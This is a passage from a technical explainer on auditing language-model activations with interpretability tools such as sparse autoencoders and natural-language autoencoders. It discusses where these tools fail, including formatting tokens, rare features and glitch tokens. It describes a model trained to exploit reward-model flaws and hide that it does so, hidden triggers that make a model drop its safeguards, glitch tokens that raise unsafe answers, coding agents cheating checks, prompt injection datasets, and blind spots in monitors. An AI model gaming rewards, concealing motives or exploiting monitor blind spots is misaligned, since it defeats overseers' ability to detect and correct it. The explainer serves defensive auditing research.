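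The same paper shows how much neighbouring template tokens can differ. It combined activations as in "king − man + woman" and checked whether the NLA's descriptions included the expected answer, "queen". At the word's own position, 80 to 87% of descriptions did. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, 54% did for Qwen2.5-7B. At the next token, which names the speaker, no model's descriptions mentioned any of the words involved. At the line break that follows, only Llama 3.3 70B's descriptions included the answer, in 87% of cases. An auditor who checked only the token that names the speaker would wrongly conclude that chat markers carry no information.

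These results show what an explanation reveals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives better evidence that a model uses such differences. It compared 33 finetuned models with their originals and averaged each pair's difference in activations over the first five tokens of random web text. Adding that average while a model was writing produced text that resembled its finetuning data. For example, a model finetuned on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with a cake recipe. Removing the difference made the models worse on their finetuning data and better on unrelated text, so it had already been affecting their predictions.

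The paper suggests that the traces may be a kind of overfitting, because mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them. A model that acquired a hidden behaviour during broader training might not have them. The traces also appeared on whatever tokens came first, which suggests that a token's position early in the text can matter more than whether it is a formatting token.

### Easy to reconstruct, costly to replace

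The first token of a text shows the opposite mismatch. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and found that activations at the first position were by far the easiest to reconstruct relative to their size. But in most layers they were also more than ten times as long as other activations, and replacing them with their reconstructions in those layers damaged the model's predictions significantly more than doing so at other positions.

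They are easy to label too. The SAEs for one layer always learned a feature for the first position, and its typical value there was between 14.6 and 14.8. "First token of the text" is close to a complete explanation of that feature. An auditor who used reconstruction error to decide where an SAE's mistakes matter would rank the first token lowest, although mistakes there do unusually heavy damage.

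The reason is probably how the model uses the activation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the long component does little for the prediction at the first token and mainly serves attention at later ones. Their texts were 64 tokens long, so an error at the first token could affect 63 later positions. The damage depends on how many tokens rely on the activation and has little to do with its content or how well it is explained.

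### Massive activations and attention sinks

An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones. The weights must add up to one, so the head has to distribute the full weight even when no token is relevant. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives a large share of the weight regardless of its meaning.

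Sinks usually coincide with massive activations, in which a few entries of the vector are several orders of magnitude larger than normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two arise in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself. The early attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, which turns it towards a particular direction $s$.
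2. One or two early blocks, mostly feed-forward ones, amplify that direction. In a few entries their output is roughly $\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$, with a very large $\lambda$, so a token that lines up with $s$ gets enormous values and other tokens get almost nothing.
3. Later layers typically add updates a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the values persist until one or more late blocks add similar values with the opposite sign.

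Whether a token produces massive activations depends mostly on its position. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. The main exceptions are full stops and line breaks. In early layers, these tokens can attend mostly to themselves whatever comes before them, so they go through much the same process as the first token.

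Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so a massive activation leaves the other entries close to zero. For example, two tokens with the activations $(1000, 3, -2)$ and $(1000, -4, 1)$ become about $(1, 0.003, -0.002)$ and $(1, -0.004, 0.001)$ when scaled to length one. The next layer receives nearly the same vector from both, although they differed in every entry except the large one. Many attention heads learn to use this near-constant vector as a default target.

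A full stop with a massive activation can be important to the model even though its content is almost irrelevant. Zeroing the activation would remove a target that many attention heads rely on, and the model would probably get much worse. Replacing it with a massive activation from an unrelated text should change very little. A study that used only zeroing would list this full stop among the most important tokens, even though an auditor would learn almost nothing from a description of it.

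This can't be true of every delimiter, since the line break in the couplet held a plan. Massive activations are easy to recognise by their length, so researchers could separate them from delimiters like that one before explaining anything. They would have to do so before scaling the activations for NLA training, which discards their length.

Models don't need massive activations to work well. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. An extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%, and the model predicted text slightly better. A gate on the attention output removed both sinks and massive activations with little downside. But a model that learned to work without a sink is very different from one that loses its sink after training,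 so these results don't show that it is safe to ignore sinks in existing models.

The details of how massive activations form are still in dispute. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction, which makes the inputs to later attention layers less varied. The formula with $\lambda$ assumes that a gating function inside the feed-forward block passes its input through almost unchanged, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this is true of only a small number of models. The paper instead attributes massive activations to a single channel that triggers them when its value is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

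### When punctuation really is redundant

Some punctuation does seem to be dispensable. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model, which they had trained to answer small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They zeroed the activations of all full stops and question marks at one layer and measured accuracy. Then they did the reverse and zeroed everything else. The combination of results is more informative than either alone:

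| Accuracy without punctuation | Accuracy with only punctuation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The answer depends on information held at the punctuation |
| High | High | The punctuation holds a copy of information that is also elsewhere |
| Low | Low | The punctuation holds part of what the model needs, or zeroing disrupts the model |
| High | Low | The model doesn't need the punctuation at this layer for this task |

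In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. In the DeepSeek model, this was true only in the first of 24 layers, and in Gemma it wasn't true in any layer. Gemma could still answer from punctuation alone in three layers, so the full stops and question marks there held a copy of information that was also stored elsewhere. An auditor could skip such tokens with little risk if the tools explain the other copy well.

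GPT-2 may depend on punctuation partly because of where it appears. In the example puzzle, the question mark is the last token, where the model has to produce its answer, and in the last five layers the question mark alone was enough. Zeroing the full stops in the first five layers ruined accuracy, which suggests that they were passing on information from the sentences they ended.

In the DeepSeek model, zeroing made punctuation look unimportant in nearly every layer. But Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different puzzle, then asked about that puzzle. With the swap at layer 4, the model gave the other puzzle's answer about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 20% at other layers. So the full stop could influence the answer even at a layer where the model didn't need it. Zeroing removes one copy of the information and leaves the others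 intact, while a swap introduces conflicting information, which the model apparently sometimes uses.

The same swap barely affected Gemma. Of the three models' results, this is the best evidence that full stops can be ignored, though only for one kind of puzzle and after special training.

Deleting punctuation from the text itself gives less favourable results. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) removed punctuation and common function words from prompts and found that performance dropped consistently on tasks that require specialist knowledge or a long context. It dropped even when GPT-4o chose what to remove and was told to preserve the meaning. As with the missing chat markers, part of the drop may come from the strange input.

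Deletion is nevertheless one of the few tests researchers can run on models whose activations are private. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 questions about cause and effect a hundred times each, then a hundred more times with each token removed in turn. The model always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working", although the word had no bearing on the calculation. Removing the description of the causal structure, which a formal solution requires, lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. People therefore can't reliably judge which tokens are incidental without testing them.

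To show that a formatting token is inert, researchers would have to keep the text fixed and change only the token's activation. For "Flight 382 to Ouagadougou leaves at noon.", they could replace the activation at the full stop with the one from the same sentence about Flight 517, one layer at a time, and ask the model which flight leaves at noon. If the answer stays at 382 whichever layer is patched, the full stop isn't needed to carry the number for that question. They should also replace the activations at the number, at an early layer, and confirm that the answer changes to 517, because otherwise a null result might only mean that the test doesn't work.

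In a longer document, the line break after the sentence may hold the number too, so the researchers should also swap all the nearby formatting tokens together. If that changes the answer when no single swap did, the tokens held redundant copies of the number, and an auditor who skipped all of them could miss it. If the joint swap also leaves the answers unchanged, across questions that depend on the number, the destination and the layout of the text, the claim holds for those tokens in that model.

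## Rare tokens and rare features

SAEs and NLAs learn from examples, so a rare representation can be hard to explain simply because they have few examples to learn from. Rarity also lowers every measure of importance that averages over ordinary text. A representation that is hard to explain can therefore look unimportant only because it is rare.

A rare token is a vocabulary entry that seldom appears in text, while a rare feature is any representation that is seldom active. A rare feature can be active on common words, for example when a particular combination of them sets off unusual behaviour.

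### Why tools learn common things first

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation. Ignoring the feature adds roughly $p\,a^2$ to an SAE's average squared error. Learning a feature active on one token in ten therefore reduces the error roughly 100,000 times as much as learning an equally long one active on one token in a million. In a training set of 300 million tokens, the first feature would be active 30 million times and the second only 300 times.

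Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, measured the result in GPT-2 small. They ran single tokens through the model, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and checked how well a public SAE reconstructed the activations. In all three layers they plotted, reconstruction error fell as the token's frequency in web text rose. Common tokens also needed fewer active features. The curve was flatter for pairs of tokens, probably in part because many pairs consist of common tokens.

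These activations carry no information from earlier text, so the curve shows only how well the SAE has learned the token itself. Earlier text can make frequent tokens such as spaces hard to reconstruct.

Dooms and Wilhelm found that the most common tokens get a feature to themselves, while less common ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. This fits the counts given earlier for GPT-2's first layer, where tokens beyond the 10,000th most frequent have about a tenth as many single-token features per vocabulary entry as those between the 1,000th and the 10,000th. Sharing loses detail, so if a fragment of "Ouagadougou" shares a feature with fragments of other place names, the SAE can show that the text mentions a place but not which one.

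Their remedy is to give the SAE a lookup table with one vector for every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The table supplies a typical activation for the token, so the features only have to describe what the context adds. SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each SAE for complexity, from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep meaning. The table raised the average score from 1.1 to 2.9 for one design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another. The samples are small, but they suggest that ordinary SAEs use much of their capacity to memorise common tokens. Such a table also has entries for rare tokens, but it doesn't directly help SAEs represent rare ideas expressed in common words.

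### Why rare features are probably packed most tightly

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. A 4,000-dimensional space has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in that space typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.016, where identical directions have an overlap of 1.

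Overlap causes interference. If an activation contains an amount $a_1$ of one feature and $a_2$ of another, with directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length one, reading off the first feature gives

$$u_1 \cdot (a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2) = a_1 + a_2\,(u_1 \cdot u_2)$$

The last term is the error, which is zero when the second feature is inactive. When only the second feature is active, the reading is a weak false signal, which the model can remove by ignoring small values. The serious errors occur when both features are active, which happens on a fraction $p_1 p_2$ of tokens if the features are independent.

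Two features that are each active on one token in 10 will coincide on one token in 100, while two that are each active on one token in 10,000 will coincide on one token in 100 million. The training pressure to keep the rare pair apart is therefore a million times weaker, so we should expect rare features to overlap more.

The argument assumes that rare features occur independently of each other, but often they don't. Rare terms from the same branch of medicine tend to appear together, so separating them helps a model more than the calculation implies. A model can also leave out a feature, as Bal's toy model did with the ten features that counted least towards its training score.

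Tight packing also makes rare features harder for an SAE to find. If a rare feature's direction lies close to a mixture of common ones, the SAE can reconstruct most of it from those with little squared error. The resulting list of features would contain only familiar concepts, and an auditor couldn't tell from it that a rare one was present.

### The neurons that affect rare tokens

Research on individual neurons suggests that models neglect rare tokens less than the tools do, which makes poor explanations of those tokens more of a concern. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, studied the last feed-forward layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed when the next token was rare.

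They then ranked the neurons by this effect. For common tokens, the effect declined down the ranking as a power law. For rare tokens, about 1% of neurons stood clearly above that curve, and most of the rest had a negligible effect. The influential neurons tended to be active together. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), published by the same researchers a few months earlier, reports that this group forms gradually during training from neurons that start out alike.

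A follow-up, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), puts the group at 15 to 20 neurons in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. It finds that no particular attention heads are responsible for activating them. Removing a single head reduced their activity by about 8%, hardly more than removing a random one, while removing every head in a layer reduced it by more than 40%.

So the model's predictions of rare tokens depend unusually heavily on a few neurons, but this doesn't show that those neurons encode anything specific about each token. Some may make all rare tokens more or less likely, and a description of such a neuron would tell an auditor little. Liu and colleagues also measured how much the loss changed but not in which direction, so neurons that made predictions worse counted as influential too. And they excluded the very rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, although the claim that hard-to-explain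 representations are unimportant most needs testing on those tokens.

### Tokens the model has barely learned

A model's vocabulary can contain tokens that almost never appeared in its training data. Developers build the vocabulary from frequent strings in one collection of text, then train the model on another. If a string is common in the first collection but scarce in the second, it becomes a token that the model is barely trained on. Tokens that cause odd behaviour, often for this reason, are called glitch tokens.

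They are still widespread. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one test on 12% to 20% of entries. They failed the repetition test on 7% to 10%, which is the more informative figure because language models are generally bad at counting characters. These tests measure behaviour, and some failures may have causes other than a lack of training.

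One example is "fortawesome", which is a single token in the model tested. The model described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, but a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome".

Tang and colleagues then replaced each failing token with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same characters. After this, 85% of the failing tokens passed all three tests. The swap works much like patching, since it changes the representation but not the input text. The fault therefore lay in what the model had learned about the original token.

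It also shows that the damage can spread beyond the token itself. Among sampled glitch tokens in five models, 71% caused a failure on at least one of three practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in code. The replacements raised average accuracy on these tasks from 45% to 68%. A poorly learned token can also affect whether a model refuses a request. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23% of the time, and the replacements cut this to 6%. The replacements had a milder effect on ordinary prose, making the 32 tokens after a glitch token only about 4% easier to predict.

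Such a token also makes it harder to say what counts as a correct explanation. If the model can't repeat "fortawesome", the activation may not identify the string, in which case no tool could recover it from the activation. Researchers could run an NLA on the activation before and after the replacement. If the explanation mentioned forts before the replacement and icons after it, the first explanation would be wrong about the text but would correctly describe the model's representation of it.

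Auditors can find many of these tokens without running the model on any text. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed only the matrix that turns GPT-OSS-120B's final activation into scores for the vocabulary, and picked out a Chinese string, roughly "plant encyclopedia", that users already knew as a glitch token. *MUTANT* (2025) instead adds dummy tokens that never occur in the training data and looks for real tokens whose vectors end up close to theirs. The number of under-trained tokens depends partly on how developers build the vocabulary. *MUTANT* compared two tokenizers with the same first 90% of their vocabulary, and the one that filled the rest with multi-word phrases produced far fewer such tokens than the one that continued with word fragments.

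Strange behaviour doesn't have to involve a rare token. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a LessWrong post, describes such behaviour in Claude Opus 5 when it is given the phrase "see the below". The model responds as if it were continuing an unfinished prompt, then firmly attributes the text it made up to the user. Tang and colleagues cite the post as evidence of glitch tokens, but the words in the phrase are all common, so a search for under-trained tokens would miss them.

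### Why averages make rare things look unimportant

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and removing it from one of those tokens changes the output by $e$ on average. Removing it where it is inactive changes nothing, so its average importance over all tokens is

$$I = p \cdot e + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p\,e$$

The following table applies this to two invented features.

| Feature | Active on | Effect when active | Average effect |
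|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 token in 10 | 0.01 nats | 0.001 nats |
| B | 1 token in 1,000,000 | 5 nats | 0.000005 nats |

Feature B's average effect is 200 times smaller than A's, but its effect when active is 500 times larger. If the model is certain of the next token, a change of 0.01 nats lowers that token's probability to 99%, and a change of 5 nats lowers it to 0.7%.

B's average would also be hard to estimate. In a random sample of 100,000 tokens, B has a 90% chance of never being active, in which case its measured importance is zero. If it is active once, the estimate is ten times too high.

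The formula also shows how frequency can confound a comparison of difficulty with importance. Rare features tend to be harder to explain because the tool has few examples of them, and their average importance is low because $p$ is small. Difficulty and average importance would therefore be negatively correlated across a model's features even if difficulty were unrelated to the effect $e$. Researchers can avoid this by comparing features with similar frequencies, or by using the effect when active as the measure of importance.

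Training relies on a similar average. If removing A and B damages predictions by the amounts in the table, A improves that average 200 times as much as B, so training drops B first when the model is short of space. Rare features that survive training may therefore tend to have large effects when active, but a weak one can survive too, because rare features seldom interfere with others and so take up less capacity.

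For a hidden trigger, even the frequency $p$ is misleading. Suppose someone has trained a model to drop its safeguards when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text. If the feature that detects the phrase has an effect of 5 nats, its average importance is 0.000000005 nats. But the person who planted the phrase can include it in every prompt. An average over ordinary text measures only the risk of accidental use, which isn't the main concern.

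### A motive missing from the tool's training data

A concept can be rare in the text used to train a tool and yet central to the model under study. The clearest test of this is the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation, described earlier. It was first trained on invented documents about a paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 flaws shared by the systems used to score AI answers. It then learned to exploit 47 of those flaws in its answers and to conceal this.

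In earlier work described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues gave AI auditors SAEs for investigating this model. Auditors could succeed when the SAE's training text included the invented documents, and failed when it didn't. This fits the calculation for SAEs above. If a concept never occurs in the SAE's training text, $p$ is zero, so learning it doesn't reduce reconstruction error, however much the concept affects the model. Recipes with chocolate, by contrast, are common on the internet, which may be why the generic SAE had a feature for that habit.

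An auditor without those documents is in a difficult position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on them may mainly be an elaborate way to search the training data. A direct search might then work just as well. Auditors who could search only the first-stage data often found the invented documents almost immediately, and adding an NLA didn't help them. Anthropic notes that, in practice, the data responsible for a model's misbehaviour may be extremely rare, or there may be no specific data to find.

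The NLA could identify the motive even though its training text didn't include the documents either. But both of its halves started as copies of the altered model, which had been trained on text about the Oxford paper. Training on generic text seems to have taught the verbalizer to put into words information it already contained, whereas the SAE started without that information. The comparison therefore shows that starting from the audited model can make up for a gap in the tool's training data, but not that NLAs are better at rare concepts in general.

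A useful control would be to train the NLA from the original Haiku 3.5 and apply it to the altered version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully. If the transferred NLA described the chocolate but not the scoring flaws, the starting point would be the likely explanation.

The practical advantage of NLAs is also limited, since they helped auditors connect an odd habit to its cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits found. Repeating an investigation can help because most single runs fail. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier agent that uncovered the hidden goal in 13% of single runs and in 42% when it pooled the results of many. That agent used a different model and different tools, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with those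 for NLAs.

### When it is reasonable to ignore a rare feature

Most rare features are probably harmless. A model needs to represent obscure surnames, discontinued products and minor villages, and getting one wrong rarely matters to anyone except the person asking. Even among the vocabulary entries that failed Tang and colleagues' tests, 15 to 29% failed only at counting characters. An auditor would not have time to investigate every rare feature as a possible backdoor.

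But this only supports giving each rare feature a low priority at first. A small average effect doesn't justify dismissing a particular feature. For that, the auditor needs evidence about what happens when the feature is active.

The auditor can first collect or write texts that activate the feature, including some in which harmful behaviour would be possible, then patch in the feature's value from a similar text and measure the effect on the whole answer. Switching the feature on in texts where it is normally inactive also helps, because a trigger may do nothing visible until the model gets a request it would otherwise refuse. If the output barely changes, or changes only trivially, such as by swapping one synonym for another, the auditor has a good reason to move on.

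The number of tests needed depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. If $n$ randomly chosen activations of a feature produce no harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about $3/n$. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be 1%. A feature that activates on one token in a million will activate a million times in a trillion tokens of use, so a 1% rate would mean 10,000 harmful cases. That may be acceptable if the harm is a misspelt product name, but not if the model helps someone make a weapon. The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs unlike those tested.

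None of this is possible for a feature that no tool has isolated. An auditor can then only examine activations directly, including some chosen at random, and even a large sample may not contain the activation that matters.

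## How to divide an audit's attention

Auditors can't explain every activation. The evidence on numbers, formatting and rare tokens favours choosing which activations to examine by their importance, rather than skipping those the tool describes badly. Auditors can then choose a tool based on how hard the activation is to explain. If a position affects the model's behaviour but the verbalizer can't explain it, they can use a linear probe or a patching test.

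### A procedure

Under this rule, an audit of one transcript could go as follows:

1. Name the threat as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the model following an instruction hidden in a document?", and choose an output that would show it, such as the first word of the forbidden action.
2. Estimate how much each position affects that output, using gradients, and patch some positions to check the estimates.
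3. Estimate how well each available tool works on each kind of position.
4. Use both estimates to choose a tool for each position, and keep part of the budget for positions picked at random.

For the third step, the auditor has to estimate difficulty for groups of tokens rather than for each position. An NLA's reconstruction error at a position is available only after the NLA has written its explanation, which is the work the auditor wants to avoid. One way to make the estimate is to plant known facts in practice texts, have the NLA explain fifty digits, fifty line breaks and fifty ordinary words, and count how often the explanations in each group mention the planted facts.

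The two estimates give four combinations:

| Importance | Explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Good | Explain the position and its neighbours, then test the main claim by patching or by editing the prompt |
| High | Poor | Use a probe for the named threat, patch in an activation from a harmless text, or try another layer |
| Low | Good | Read a few if there is budget left |
| Low | Poor | Leave to the random share |

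Probes and patches give the auditor less information than a good explanation would. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and a patch shows that a position matters without showing what information it holds. That is often enough to check for a threat the auditor has already named, but the auditor still needs open-ended descriptions to find threats nobody has thought of.

### What an explanation is worth

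We can compare the options by their expected value per unit of effort:

$$V = \frac{p\,q\,L}{c}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the position holds something that matters to the threat, $q$ is the chance that the tool reveals it if it is there, $L$ is the harm from missing it, and $c$ is the effort. Apart from $L$, this is a standard result about searching. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, considers an object hidden in one of several boxes, where each box takes some time to search and a search can miss the object. The searcher minimizes the average time to find it by always opening the box with the highest chance of success per unit of time, $pq/c$.

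Some invented numbers show how the rule works when $L$ is the same everywhere:

| Position and tool | $p$ | $q$ | $c$ | $pq/c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word, NLA | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Influential digit, NLA | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Influential digit, probe | 0.10 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.020 |

An auditor who has only an NLA should check the ordinary word first, even though the digit is ten times as likely to matter. With a probe, checking the digit is worth more than three times as much as checking the word. Difficulty is therefore a reason to skip a position only if every available tool fails there. In that case, the auditor should record the position as unexamined rather than safe.

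There is some evidence that switching tools helps. Bowkis and Africa (2026), in *Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked small open models whether coding agents had cheated, using transcripts in which some agents had passed a check without doing the task. They recorded each model's activation at its answer. Classifiers given the NLA's explanation of this activation beat the model's own answer on all but one dataset, but a probe on the activation did best overall. Most of the work in using a probe is collecting labelled examples and training it. Applying it to every position in a transcript then takes almost no compute, so $c$ falls as the audit grows.

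The same quantities show how much an auditor should conclude when a tool finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the position matters becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{1 - p\,q}$$

If $p$ was 0.10, finding nothing with the probe lowers it to 0.02, while finding nothing with the NLA lowers it only to 0.095, so an innocent-looking explanation of a hard activation provides very little reassurance.

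### Estimating importance cheaply

The earlier gradient estimate also works here if we replace the reconstruction error with the difference in activations between the transcript and a matched one without the threat. Researchers call this attribution patching. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), it takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with real patching in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one, the correlation between the two was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. Anyone using the method on a new model should first patch a sample of positions to check the estimates.

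Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change. They propose a warning score,

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\, \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. When the score is far below 1, the estimate is usually sound. When it is near 1, the curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign, so they compute a correction for those cases only.

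A few real patches can also improve the estimates for positions that nobody patches. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) estimated the effects of individual neurons with a budget of 256 patches per layer. They used a small part of the budget on a sample that included neurons with large and small estimated effects, and shifted all the unpatched estimates by the sample's median error. They used the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same running time only on the largest estimates.

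It was essential to estimate the shift from a representative sample. When the researchers used the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the average error increased in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks. However, both ways of choosing which neurons to patch found nearly all of the ten largest effects. So patching the neurons with the largest estimates is enough to find the most influential ones, but showing that the rest are unimportant requires a representative sample of them. The same probably applies to token positions, although the study didn't test them. Even accurate estimates can miss a position whose information is also stored elsewhere.

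### Where relevant explanations turn up

Torrielli and colleagues ran the largest study of which positions to explain. They used the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to explain every token in four collections of transcripts, producing 4.7 million explanations. Two collections, OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust, contain prompt injections, which are text written to replace the model's instructions. The other two involve concealment. Liars' Bench contains honest and dishonest answers, and the fourth collection comes from models trained to hide a secret word. Liars' Bench covered only two of the models, so there were 14 combinations of model and collection.

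A judge model read each explanation separately and decided whether it was about the threat. The researchers then tested which of 13 signals would have picked out the relevant positions before any explanation existed. They computed these signals from the model's next-token probabilities, attention and activations. The best single signal came from the activations in 11 of the 14 combinations.

But a simpler ranker beat the best signal in 12 of the 14. It used only the structure of the chat, meaning whether a token belonged to the system message, the user's message, the reply or the template, and how far along it was. Such rankers are usually scored by the chance that a randomly chosen relevant position ranks above an irrelevant one, so guessing scores 0.5. Chat structure scored between 0.65 and 0.94, while no single signal scored above 0.80. Using this ranker doesn't require running the model,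 but it needs labelled transcripts to learn from.

One weakness of the signals is that their meaning depends on the threat. The model tends to be fairly sure what comes next at positions relevant to an injected instruction, because the instruction is fluent text, but it is less certain at the relevant positions when it is withholding a word. An auditor who gets this relationship backwards does worse than chance. Several signals also give their top rank to a token with a massive activation, such as the first token of the text. In seven of the ten combinations where relevant explanations were scarce, the best signal's top choice was never relevant.

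The researchers then limited the budget to 5% of the positions in each transcript. They counted an audit as successful if at least one explanation was relevant, and compared the success rate with that of explaining everything:

| Collection | Chat structure | Random choice | Chat structure, three relevant explanations required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
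| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Liars' Bench | 81.3% | – | – |

The typical transcript had between 74 and 264 tokens, depending on the collection, so 5% meant roughly 4 to 13 explanations. Tensor Trust is a weak test of the ranker, because the judge called 68 to 86% of all positions relevant and almost any choice would have worked. On Liars' Bench, only 1 to 2% were relevant, and the evidence was spread over the whole conversation. The last column matters because claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable, and finding three relevant explanations takes a larger budget than finding one.

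Chat structure has an advantage here that it may lack elsewhere, because each collection puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation and the ranker can learn that location. The study didn't include long transcripts of agents at work, where a threat could be almost anywhere. Bowkis and Africa used such transcripts and explained eight evenly spaced positions in each. Most of the explanations described the local format, such as command-line output, and on one task they were nearly identical for a run that cheated and a run that didn't. Choosing positions by attention was no better. The activation at the answer to their follow-up question was at least as informative, so an auditor may be able to create a useful position by asking the model a question.

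Skipping formatting tokens would have been a mistake in this study. On Liars' Bench, the template tokens just before the reply produced relevant explanations more often than the input did, about four times as often for Gemma 3 27B and twice as often for Llama 3.3 70B. A model also computes the activations at these tokens before it writes anything, so an auditor could read them in time to stop a harmful reply.

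### Relevance is not causal importance

The judge's label shows that an explanation mentions the threat, not that the activation affected what the model did. In Tensor Trust, for example, the prompt instructs the model to protect an access code, and explanations counted as relevant even when the model was simply obeying this instruction. As a result, relevant explanations were less common in transcripts where the attack succeeded than in the others. On Liars' Bench, about two thirds of the relevant positions for Llama 3.3 70B were in system messages. Many of these messages instructed the model to lie, which an auditor could have learned by reading them.

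Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested directly whether explanations reveal causes. They collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and used an AI investigator to edit the prompts until it found what caused the behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that returns numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

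The researchers then asked another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle. Those with a tool could make up to five queries per prediction, and each NLA or SAE query could cover up to 32 positions. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but among the edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

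Tools of this kind are still useful, since they have helped auditors find hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. But their explanations seem better for deciding what to test than for showing what caused an answer. In the value formula, a relevant explanation is therefore weak evidence about $p$. If the auditor can run the model, editing the prompt is a direct and often cheap test. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost one or two dollars.

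### When the sample and the tool both miss

In the blackmail scenario mentioned at the start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 random explanations per response and counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation mentioned a test. Even so, the explanations revealed Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion of a test less often than the model's own words did.

Sampling is part of the problem. If the model states its suspicion in 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss the statement entirely about 60% of the time. But the researchers also found that the explanations of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention a test. A larger sample from that part of the response might not have helped, because $q$ was close to zero even where the model had just stated its suspicion.

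Reading the response would have revealed the statement with almost no effort, so that step should come before any explanation, but it can't replace explanations. The NLA method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the study's 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion.

Explaining more tokens also increases false alarms when one suspicious explanation is enough to flag a transcript. If one explanation in a thousand mentions a test for no good reason, an auditor who checks 50 explanations per transcript will wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, and one who checks 2,000 will wrongly flag 86%. An auditor who extends coverage therefore needs a stricter rule, such as flagging a transcript only when the claim recurs.

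### How much text one explanation should cover

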